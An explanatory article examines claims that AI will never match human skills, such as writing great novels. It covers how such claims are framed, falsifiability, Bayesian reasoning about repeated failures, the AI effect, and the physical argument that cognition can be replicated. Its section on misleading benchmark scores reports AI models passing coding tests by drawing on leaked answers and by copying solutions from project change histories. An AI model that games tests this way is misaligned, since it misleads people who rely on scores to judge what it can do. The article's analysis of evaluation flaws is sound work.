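# Predictions about the limits of AI: why claims that machines will never match human skills are hard to assess

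## What a prediction about the limits of AI says

Predictions about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) are claims that machines will never match people at some skill, or will not do so for a long time. Philosophers, mathematicians, novelists and AI researchers have made them about skills as different as playing chess and writing fiction. Others, often in the same years, have predicted that machines would soon have the same skills. These disputes involve three questions: whether any machine could ever have the skill, whether the methods engineers now use will produce one that does, and when. People often argue about one question with evidence that bears on another, partly because the predictions are usually too short to make clear which question is meant.

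To check the claim that a machine will never write a great novel, one would have to know which machines it covers, what exactly the machine has to do, how good the result must be, how much money and human help the machine may use, and by when it must finish. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022) makes a similar point in *Will AI Succeed?*, where he says the answer to the title question depends on what one means by "AI", "succeed" and perhaps even "will".

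### The five parts of a limit claim

The claim that machines will never write good novels depends on what counts as a machine. In the 2021 Nautilus article *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, argued that a computer's processor can carry out only the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. He argued that these operations yield equations, which hold in both directions, while a story needs causes that run one way. Fletcher thinks brains can reason about causes because neurons pass signals in one direction. But he also counts the brain as a machine, and he grants that some "post-computer technology" might one day write novels, so his "never" applies only to electronic computers.

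In *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, the journalist Ian Leslie makes a claim about AI in general, but both his reasons concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the values to improve the predictions. To write, the model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers now often add training in step-by-step reasoning and in the use of tools such as web search. Leslie objects that such models only recombine a blurred version of what people have already written, and that they know words without knowing what it is like to walk barefoot on grass. Even if both objections are correct, they don't show that a machine with a different design could never supplant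 human novelists.

His full title also combines two tasks, supplanting novelists and winning the Booker Prize. A machine could win the prize once without putting anyone out of work. A task can be as small as writing a paragraph of description or as large as everything people do with their minds. A system that can do the latter is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of AGI vary. Under a conversational definition, which goes back to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine qualifies if people who exchange text messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Economic definitions are stricter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked different groups about two of these economic definitions. One group forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better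 and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. The other group forecast the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about 70 years apart, but suspect that the wording of the questions explains much of the gap. A forecast of "AGI" that does not define the term could mean either.

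The word "great" also needs a standard. Researchers usually set one with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing, lists criteria for fiction such as whether the plot holds together, whether the characters change for good reasons and whether the theme has depth. These criteria make scores easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide what counts as depth. A survey of the field, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), notes that the reliability of any judge of creative writing, human or machine, depends on a consensus that does not always exist.

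*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows that whether AI matches human writers can depend on who is judging. Writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human prose. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. With the same models and instructions, 516 college-educated general readers clearly preferred the AI excerpts, and the figure was 1.82. The general readers also hardly agreed among themselves. On a scale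 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on quality, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

Resources include human help, and prize-winning works linked to AI vary widely in how much of it they involved. The online list *Award-Winning AI Literature* includes a Japanese story that won a grand prize in 2026 and whose author apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. It also includes a Slovak poetry collection that won a national prize in 2021, for which two people trained a language model on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. Three French entrepreneurs have since announced a prize for fiction co-written with AI, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). Other cases are disputed. *Nächster Vorfall* (Zessnik, 2026) reports an allegation that AI generated almost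 all of the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, and *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) recounts how El País published a detector's rating of an award-winning Peruvian novel as 99 percent AI-generated. Even if the detector is right, readers cannot tell from its score how many drafts a person threw away or how closely that person steered the plot. Someone who means that AI will never match a human skill unaided has to include "unaided" in the claim.

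People leave out the date more often than any other part, perhaps because "never" sounds like a date. Leslie opens with a machine winning the Booker Prize in 2040, jokes that 2030 is more realistic, then argues that it probably won't happen.

With all five parts in place, a limit claim has this form:

> No system of class *S* will do task *T* to standard *C* at cost *R* before date *D*.

"Cost" here includes money, computing power, working time and human help. The form can also be used to compare the strength of claims. A limit claim gets stronger as *S* widens, as *R* rises and as *D* moves later, because it then rules out more. It also gets stronger as *C* falls, because if no machine can meet a low standard, none can meet a higher one. In Nautilus, Fletcher sets *C* very low, saying that computers cannot write even "the clumsiest fairytale". His claim covers fewer machines than the everyday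 one but is much bolder in the standard it says they cannot meet.

Forecasts of success can include the same details, and Turing's 1950 forecast included all of them. He expected that in about fifty years, programmers could make computers with roughly a billion bits of storage play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the computer from the human after five minutes.

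### Fixed and evolving predictions

A *fixed prediction* sets a limit for all future machines and has no date, so *S* covers everything anyone might build (or everything of some very broad kind, such as computers) and *D* is never. An *evolving prediction* concerns present systems or a stated period and comes with a probability, and its maker intends to revise it as evidence arrives. Neither label is an established term, but the word "prediction" alone doesn't distinguish the two. Some claims have features of both. Leslie, for example, has "never" in his headline and "(probably)" in the line beneath.

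The claim that AI can't write a great novel can take at least four forms. Suppose "great" means the same thing in each, for example that a named jury ranks the book with past Booker winners without knowing who or what wrote it.

1. No possible machine will ever write a great novel, whatever it costs.
2. No digital computer will ever write one, whatever it costs.
3. No language model built by present methods will write one before 2035 at a price a publisher could pay.
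4. No language model now on sale will write one unaided, at its ordinary price.

Each claim implies the ones below it but none of the ones above. Claims 1 and 2 are fixed predictions. Claim 3 becomes an evolving prediction once someone assigns it a probability. Claim 4 is about the present, and a jury could test it now.

AI's current abilities are also changing. As of December 2026, the strongest language models work as agents, carrying out long jobs with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This year they have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. It is less settled whether they can write full-length fiction. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) still describes whole novels as a challenge.

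*When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where members can change their forecasts at any time. At one point, the combined forecast of 99 members put the first AI-generated *New York Times* best seller at October 2029, and a related question gave a 52 percent chance of one by a language model before 2030. Grace and colleagues instead asked researchers about AI writing a novel or short story "good enough" to make the best-seller list. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to. The combined forecast in 2023 gave at least even odds within ten years. A machine could meet that condition without having a book published, which would leave the Metaculus question open. Both questions also replace "great" with "best-selling", which makes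 the claim checkable, but many people who say that machines will never write a great novel would reject the substitution.

Probabilities are usually judged by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration. If a machine-written best seller appears in 2029, the person who said 52 percent and the person who said 90 percent will both have put the chance above even odds. Suppose that a forecaster's "70 percent" events really happen 60 percent of the time. After *n* of them, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*), so it takes about 96 resolved questions before the ten-point gap equals two standard errors. Few people have made 96 forecasts about AI that have come due. Forecasting skill also requires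 more than calibration, since somebody who gives every event the long-run average rate will be well calibrated but no help in telling one event from another.

The way a question is asked can also change the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a set of years and asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by each one. They gave other researchers a set of probabilities and asked in what year each would be reached. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

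### What "cannot" can mean

Even a claim with all five parts doesn't include the reason the machine is supposed to fail. "Cannot" has at least five senses, and a claim needs different support depending on which one is meant.

Some things are *logically impossible*. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If someone had such a program, they could write a second one that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. This is the halting problem, and better hardware cannot solve it. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of human cognition is not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure on a computer could work it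 out. He adds that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting proof has.

Other things are *physically impossible*. No machine on Earth can answer a question from Mars within a minute of being asked, because light takes at least three minutes each way. When people call something possible in principle, they mean only that neither logic nor physics rules it out, regardless of what it would cost or when it might happen.

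A task can be possible in principle but take too much time or space to carry out. Computer scientists call such problems intractable. Rapaport's example is perfect chess. The same procedure works in principle for chess as for noughts and crosses: list every possible move and every reply, then work backwards from the final positions. For chess, the full list would need more space and time than the universe has. Yet chess programs play extremely well by using a good approximation. The limit rules out perfect play, but it doesn't prevent a program from playing better than any person, which is the standard most people had in mind when they doubted that machines could play chess.

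A task may also be *out of reach of a given method*. The trained readers' low opinion of AI prose reflected a failure of prompting, the practice of giving a finished model instructions, rather than of language models in general. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of texts, here the complete works of a single author. When they did this for 30 of the authors, the trained readers' preference reversed, and their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality rose to 1.87 times their odds of choosing the human one. The median cost was $81 per author, not counting the human work of turning raw output into a book.

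Finally, AI may simply not have done something *yet*. The same 2025 study set its limit of 450 words partly because language models could not then sustain a long narrative by themselves, and it predicted that this would change. A year later, Wan and Chen had a model keep a running record of its characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and tested it on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the stories got longer. The longest were the length of a novel, though this is a long way from writing a great one. *SAGE* (2026), which compares model-written stories with canonical literature and genre fiction, finds that models still fall systematically short of human work in skills that require a stance of one's own, but this finding applies only to current models.

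These senses run from strongest to weakest. If a task is proved logically impossible, it follows that nobody will be able to afford it, no method will achieve it and nobody will ever do it. But evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. If nobody has done a task, present methods may still be capable of it, since perhaps nobody has tried hard. The failure of one method does not show that others will fail, and a ruinous cost today does not show that a task is physically impossible. If no machine has written a great novel by December 2026, that would be consistent with the task being impossible or only five years off, so it would do very little to tell the two apart.

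## What would confirm or refute a claim that machines will never do something

One great novel written by a machine would refute the claim that no machine will ever write one. No number of bad novels would prove the claim, because next year's machine might do better. For the same reason, bad novels could not refute the prediction that a machine will write a great novel some day, though one success would prove it.

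The philosopher of science Karl Popper worked out this asymmetry for scientific statements in general. He distinguished *strictly universal* statements, which cover everything of some kind at every place and time, from *strictly existential* statements, which assert that something of some kind exists somewhere at some time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the difference with swans and unicorns. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. "No machine will ever write a great novel" is a universal statement, and its denial, "some machine will", is existential.

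Popper held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some observation could refute it. By that rule, "a machine will never do this" is scientific and "a machine will some day do this" isn't. That doesn't make the sceptics right, because a refutable statement can still be false, like "no machine will ever multiply two numbers". Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for instance, forbids perpetual motion machines. Physicists accept that prohibition partly because inventors keep failing to build one, but mostly because the same law correctly predicts the results of a great many other experiments. A claim that machines will never do something would deserve similar confidence if it followed from a theory with a similar record.

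A theory can also make a "some day" prediction testable. Popper's example is the chemical element hafnium, which chemists looked for in vain until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties. Similarly, a forecaster who specifies what kind of system will write the novel, and how much computing power it will need, gives sceptics something definite to check.

Adding a date to the claim removes the asymmetry. If someone claims that no language model will write a great novel before 2035, the claim will have proved either true or false by the start of that year.

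People can dispute an apparent refutation. Suppose a machine's novel convinces the jury, and a sceptic replies that a human editor was responsible for its quality. Popper accepted this kind of defence if it led to a new prediction that could fail. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, astronomers in the early 19th century noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. Observers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. The sceptic can likewise predict that the system will fail without its editor, and let somebody test that. But if the sceptic says only that the book lacks a quality that no reader could detect, no machine could ever refute the claim.

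A proof of impossibility could confirm that machines will never do something, because it covers every case at once, while repeated failures cover only the cases tried. Nobody has to test every program to know that none can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But to show that machines will never match a human skill, a sceptic must also show that people have the skill, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem. A proof also depends on its premises. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, but their conclusion holds only if their mathematics describes people and machines correctly. If a machine did the supposedly impossible thing, at least one premise would have to be false, even if nobody could yet say which.

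### How much a run of failures shows

Failures can't prove that a task is impossible, but they can make it more probable. Let *q* be the chance someone gives, before any attempts, to the task being impossible. If it is possible, let *h* be the chance that somebody succeeds in any given year. An impossible task is certain to produce *n* years of failure in a row. A possible one produces them with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

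> Chance that the task is impossible after *n* years of failure = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ)

AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so we set *n* = 70. If we also set *q* to 10 percent, the answer depends almost entirely on *h*. The last column gives the answer if success was impossible in the first 50 years, perhaps because computers were too slow, and *h* applies only to the last 20.

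| Yearly chance of success if possible (*h*) | Chance of 70 failures if possible | Chance of impossibility after 70 years | The same, if only the last 20 years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 87% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 99% | 48% |

Three people who agree about the history and about *q* can therefore end up at 11, 31 and 99 percent. Each failed year multiplies the odds of impossibility by 1/(1 − *h*), so the odds double about every 7 years for someone who thinks *h* is 0.1, and about every 346 years for someone who thinks it is 0.002. The same record of failure can seem damning to one person and nearly irrelevant to another because they disagree about how likely success should have been if the task were possible. The last column also shows why early failures are weak evidence when *h* rises over time. A year in which success was out of reach anyway, or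 in which nobody tried, is no evidence of impossibility.

The formula applies only when each year's attempt is as good as the last, which isn't true of every search. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a lost letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If you open seven drawers and find nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80 percent to 33 percent, while the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises from 10 percent to 33 percent, because only one is left. But if a professor forgets which drawers she has tried, her search follows the formula above with *h* = 1/8. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in the desk is still about 61 percent, but her chance of finding it on the next try has dropped to about 8 percent.

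AI research partly resembles both searches, because researchers abandon some failed methods and return to others with faster computers. To the extent that they are ruling out methods, decades of failure can make it less likely that a task is possible and, at the same time, more likely that somebody will do it next year. People find this hard to work out. None of the students whom Falk and colleagues first asked for the probabilities in the desk problem got them right. Many held one of the probabilities constant, as if the searches were independent, like coin tosses.

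Failures are also evidence about *h*. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that the task is impossible, a 45 percent chance that it is possible with *h* = 0.1, and a 45 percent chance that it is possible with *h* = 0.002. After 70 failures, *h* = 0.1 has almost no probability left. The probability of *h* = 0.002 rises to about 80 percent, while the probability that the task is impossible rises only to 20 percent. In this case, a long record of failure mainly shows that the task is hard.

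Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) uses a fuller version of this model. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Davidson starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and counts each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial. If the first-year chance of success was 1 in 1,000, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to only 21 percent. It rises to 29 percent if the first-year chance was 1 in 100, and to 67 percent if it was 1 in 10. With *h* fixed at 1 in 10, the formula above would give over 99 percent. Davidson's figure is lower because each failure also reduces his estimate of *h*. When the first-year chance is 1/*X*, the estimate after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*), so 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 74 after 64 years.

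Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains the model in *Grokking Semi-informative priors* as treating each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The same explanation appears on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, where a commenter objected that a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a clear-cut event, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials needn't be literally real, since his results depend on the numbers he puts in rather than on the shape of the model. That seems right, but it also means that the model can't settle an argument about those numbers. He chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, and calls such choices highly subjective. Someone who disagrees with him about *h*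 needs other evidence, such as how close present systems come to doing the task.

### What counts as matching a human skill

The calculation assumes that everyone will agree on what counts as a success. For human skills, that depends on at least four choices, and people who choose differently can disagree about whether the same machine has refuted the claim.

One choice is which humans the machine has to match. The average adult can't write a publishable novel or prove a new theorem, so a machine can beat the average at these things and still be poor at them. Matching the best expert is a much higher standard, and it becomes odd when it covers many different tasks. No person meets Davidson's definition of AGI, because the best surgeon isn't also the best novelist. A machine could be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived and still not meet that definition.

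People also disagree about how much help to allow. If an AI system proves a theorem, the amount of human guidance it had affects whether the proof refutes a claim that no machine would prove the theorem alone. Novelists have editors and mathematicians have colleagues, so a test that denies all help to the machine should deny it to the humans too.

A single success is enough to refute "never", provided it wasn't luck or copying, but it shows little about how reliably the machine would succeed. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's research results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, but adds that it is hard to tell how common such results are among the problems that mathematicians care about. Epoch AI therefore assembled a fixed set of unsolved problems to serve as a "denominator".

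How much reliability matters depends on how easily people can check attempts and discard the failures. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 64, and the attempts are independent. In 64 attempts it has nearly a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. If a computer can check each answer, as it can with a formal proof, people can run the system repeatedly and keep the answer that works. The same success rate would be useless in surgery, because a failed operation can't be discarded. Novels fall in between, because bad ones can be discarded, but someone has to read all 64 to find a good one.

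The last choice is whether the claim is about results or understanding. A sceptic can accept that a machine wrote a great novel and still deny that it understood the novel. The sceptic may be right, but the denial is a claim about what machines can do only if it names a task that a system without understanding would fail. Epoch AI offers a more testable version of the distinction. It judged in July 2026 that even AI's best mathematical results so far had applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. But it also says that nobody can know in advance which problems need new theory. Mathematicians will therefore have to study each solution afterwards, and they may disagree about what the machine did.

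Some tasks require the performer to be human. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, they told them to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Without such instructions, the prediction "no machine will ever serve on a jury" could stay true for centuries because the law requires jurors to be people, even if machines became far better at weighing evidence, or a legislature could refute it by changing the law, without any advance in AI.

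*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that even if machines could do every job, people might still pay for human athletes and performers because they care who is performing, and might prefer human childcare for the sake of an authentic connection. It also predicts that some resistance to AI services will fade as younger, more comfortable customers replace older ones. Other limits are a matter of definition. A machine can't win a race that is open only to humans, however fast it runs. In all these cases it helps to describe the task without mentioning who does it, for example as reaching a sound verdict or covering 100 metres. If the limit then disappears, it was not a limit on what machines can do.

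A reader may value a memoir because its events happened to its author. A machine can't offer that because it hasn't lived a human life. This is a reason to want memoirs by humans, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't write a memoir that readers would find just as moving if they didn't know its source.

### Raising the standard afterwards

Even people who agree on a standard beforehand may change it once a machine meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a recurring pattern, known as the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence after researchers get a machine to do it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by searching through huge numbers of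 moves rather than by understanding the game. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI but became ordinary engineering.

The AI effect makes predictions about AI's limits look safer than they are. Someone who stops counting each skill as real intelligence once a machine acquires it can always say that machines lack real intelligence.

Changing the standard after a machine meets it is sometimes justified. A test can be a poor measure of general intelligence from the start, and people may only discover this when a machine passes it. Among humans, skill at chess tends to go with being able to plan and learn in other areas, so it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine champion. But Deep Blue could do very little else. Its victory showed that a machine can play champion-level chess without general intelligence, so people could reasonably put less trust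 in chess as a test.

This defence can save the idea that chess-playing machines lack general intelligence, but not the prediction that no machine would ever beat the champion, which was false whatever chess requires. Popper's treatment of Neptune suggests that a critic who calls chess the wrong test should name a better one before a machine has passed it. She is learning from the evidence if she then accepts the result. But if she changes the test every time so that she never risks being wrong, her claim no longer predicts anything about what machines can do. It is also fair to ask whether people pass her new test, since a standard that most humans fail can't show that machines lack a human skill.

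### Scores that mislead

Benchmarks avoid some of these arguments because they fix the tasks and the scoring in advance. But a score can be too high if the system has seen the answers, or too low if the scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, turned out to have both problems.

The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Each problem started as a real report of a bug or a missing feature. The model gets the report and the code from before a human fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then determine whether the fix works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose slowly from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

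OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The rest of the flawed problems had other kinds of flaws.

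The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that o3 kept failing. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, are flawed. If no model could pass any of those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which makes models look better than they are. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which mentioned a detail that the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem. Each reproduced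 the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so when given only a problem's identification code. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting them.

Landgrebe and Smith cite this audit in arguing that benchmark scores don't show general ability. The contamination supports their argument, but the flawed tests count against it, since they failed models that had solved the problem. Landgrebe and Smith also cite work showing that some commercial models could guess the incorrect options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies, which they also cite, found no method of detecting contamination to be consistently reliable. They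 conclude only that contamination can rarely be ruled out when a model scores highly.

Developers can also raise a score without any leaked answers. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once monetary policymakers relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into what people now call Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One example is Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite other researchers' finding that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If 20 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 19 points too high on average.

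An obvious remedy is to write new tests. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer and harder tasks, drew partly on private code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but warn that part of it reflects harder tasks. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

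That rise isn't a clean measure of progress either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4 percent of the tasks, and a separate review by software engineers flagged 34.1 percent. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, at least 10 percentage points of a model's 80.3 percent score must have come from broken tasks. The model might have passed them through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the independent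 tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A newly written test helps only if someone has checked its scoring and models can't access the answers. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which costs more. Unsolved problems, like those Epoch AI collected, are even less prone to contamination. A model may have read all the ideas that a solution needs, as a human mathematician might have, but it can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

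## The argument that human cognition can be replicated because it is physical

Benchmark scores, even honest ones, show only what particular systems can do at present. The best-known argument that machines could match people at everything doesn't depend on them. It starts from the human brain, and if it is correct now, it was already correct in 1950, when computers could do little but arithmetic. It has three premises:

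1. Every human skill is the work of a physical system.
2. People could build another physical system that contributes the same thing to the skill.
3. A system that makes the same contribution will perform just as well.

It follows that a machine could in principle match any human skill.

The argument assumes less than physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical or depends entirely on what is physical, though people usually link the two. Someone who thinks that feelings are not physical can still accept the argument if she agrees that physical causes move a writer's pen. The physical system that would have to be replicated also includes more than a brain. A surgeon needs hands and eyes, and a novelist needs decades of experience, which the argument assumes have left physical traces in her.

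The argument has a wider version and a digital one. In the wider version, the machine can be any artefact, including a quantum computer, a circuit with continuously varying voltages, or nerve tissue grown in a laboratory. In the digital version, it has to be an ordinary computer, with cameras and limbs if the skill needs them, so the argument must also assume that whatever the brain contributes to the skill is computable. Angus Fletcher's case against computer-written novels challenges only the digital version.

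### Why a machine might do what a brain does

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) points out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. He sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Medical evidence supports his view, since a stroke can take away speech and alcohol can impair a pianist's timing.

The brain is also the main evidence that a physical system can have human skills. About eight billion human brains already exist, each running on roughly 20 watts. That doesn't prove that people could design and build such a system, or that a digital computer could be one. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch goes further. He argues that because humans have general intelligence and apes don't, the information for achieving it must lie in the relatively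 few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. That seems too quick, because a genome does nothing without a cell, and children learn most of their skills from other people. But the inherited part of the information, at least, is not astronomically large, since the whole human genome, at two bits for each of about three billion letters, fits into less than a gigabyte.

Philosophers call a function *multiply realisable* if systems made of different materials can perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the same computation can run on mechanical, electronic or magnetic parts, provided that they have enough usable states and the right organisation. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment that extends the idea to thinking. Visitors from another planet impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to have a mixture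 of gases instead of brains. It would be odd to conclude that they can't do mathematics. But the story shows only how most people would describe such visitors, not that they are possible. Chess programs are better evidence, because they exist and choose their moves so differently from people.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The most general reason for thinking that a computer could do what the brain does comes from physics. People often attribute it to the Church-Turing thesis, but that thesis is about calculation by rote. In the 1930s, the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to define precisely what a person can calculate by rote with pencil, paper and unlimited patience. Turing described an idealised device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that such a machine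 can calculate anything a person can calculate by rote. The evidence for it is strong, partly because mathematicians who defined rote calculation in different ways all arrived at the same set of functions.

But this evidence is about people following instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Church and Turing's arguments do not support the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, including a brain. Bishop's (2020) *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* traces the belief that computers could simulate the mind to the Church-Turing thesis.

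Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stated the physical claim separately. His principle, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". Deutsch counts a simulation as perfect if matching experiments on the machine and the system would give the same results with the same probabilities. "Finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine moves, that its motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and that the rule for the motion is finitely long.

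Turing machines don't satisfy the principle in this strict form if classical physics is right. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than there are finite inputs for a machine's tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can do some things faster than a Turing machine, but both can calculate the same functions of whole numbers. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* says that quantum computers change how quickly people could simulate physical processes, but not which processes they could simulate in principle.

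The principle is a conjecture. Deutsch compared it with the conservation of energy, which no observation can contradict directly because the law doesn't specify how to measure energy. Physicists test such principles indirectly, by testing theories that are consistent or inconsistent with them. If a well-tested theory implied that some device could solve the halting problem, then neither Turing machines nor Deutsch's quantum computer could simulate every physical system.

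The digital version of the argument could rest on a weaker claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Robin Gandy gave a partial argument for the claim, which Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak describe as a profound analysis supporting the thesis that every discrete, deterministic physical assembly is computable. Gandy had to assume, among other things, that no effect travels faster than some maximum speed, and he left out continuous systems, of which the brain may be one.

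Physical randomness may not be much of an obstacle to replicating human skills. If atoms decay at random, no Turing machine can reproduce the exact sequence of decays. But engineers can give a computer a source of random numbers with the same statistics, and it is hard to think of a skill that depends on one particular random sequence.

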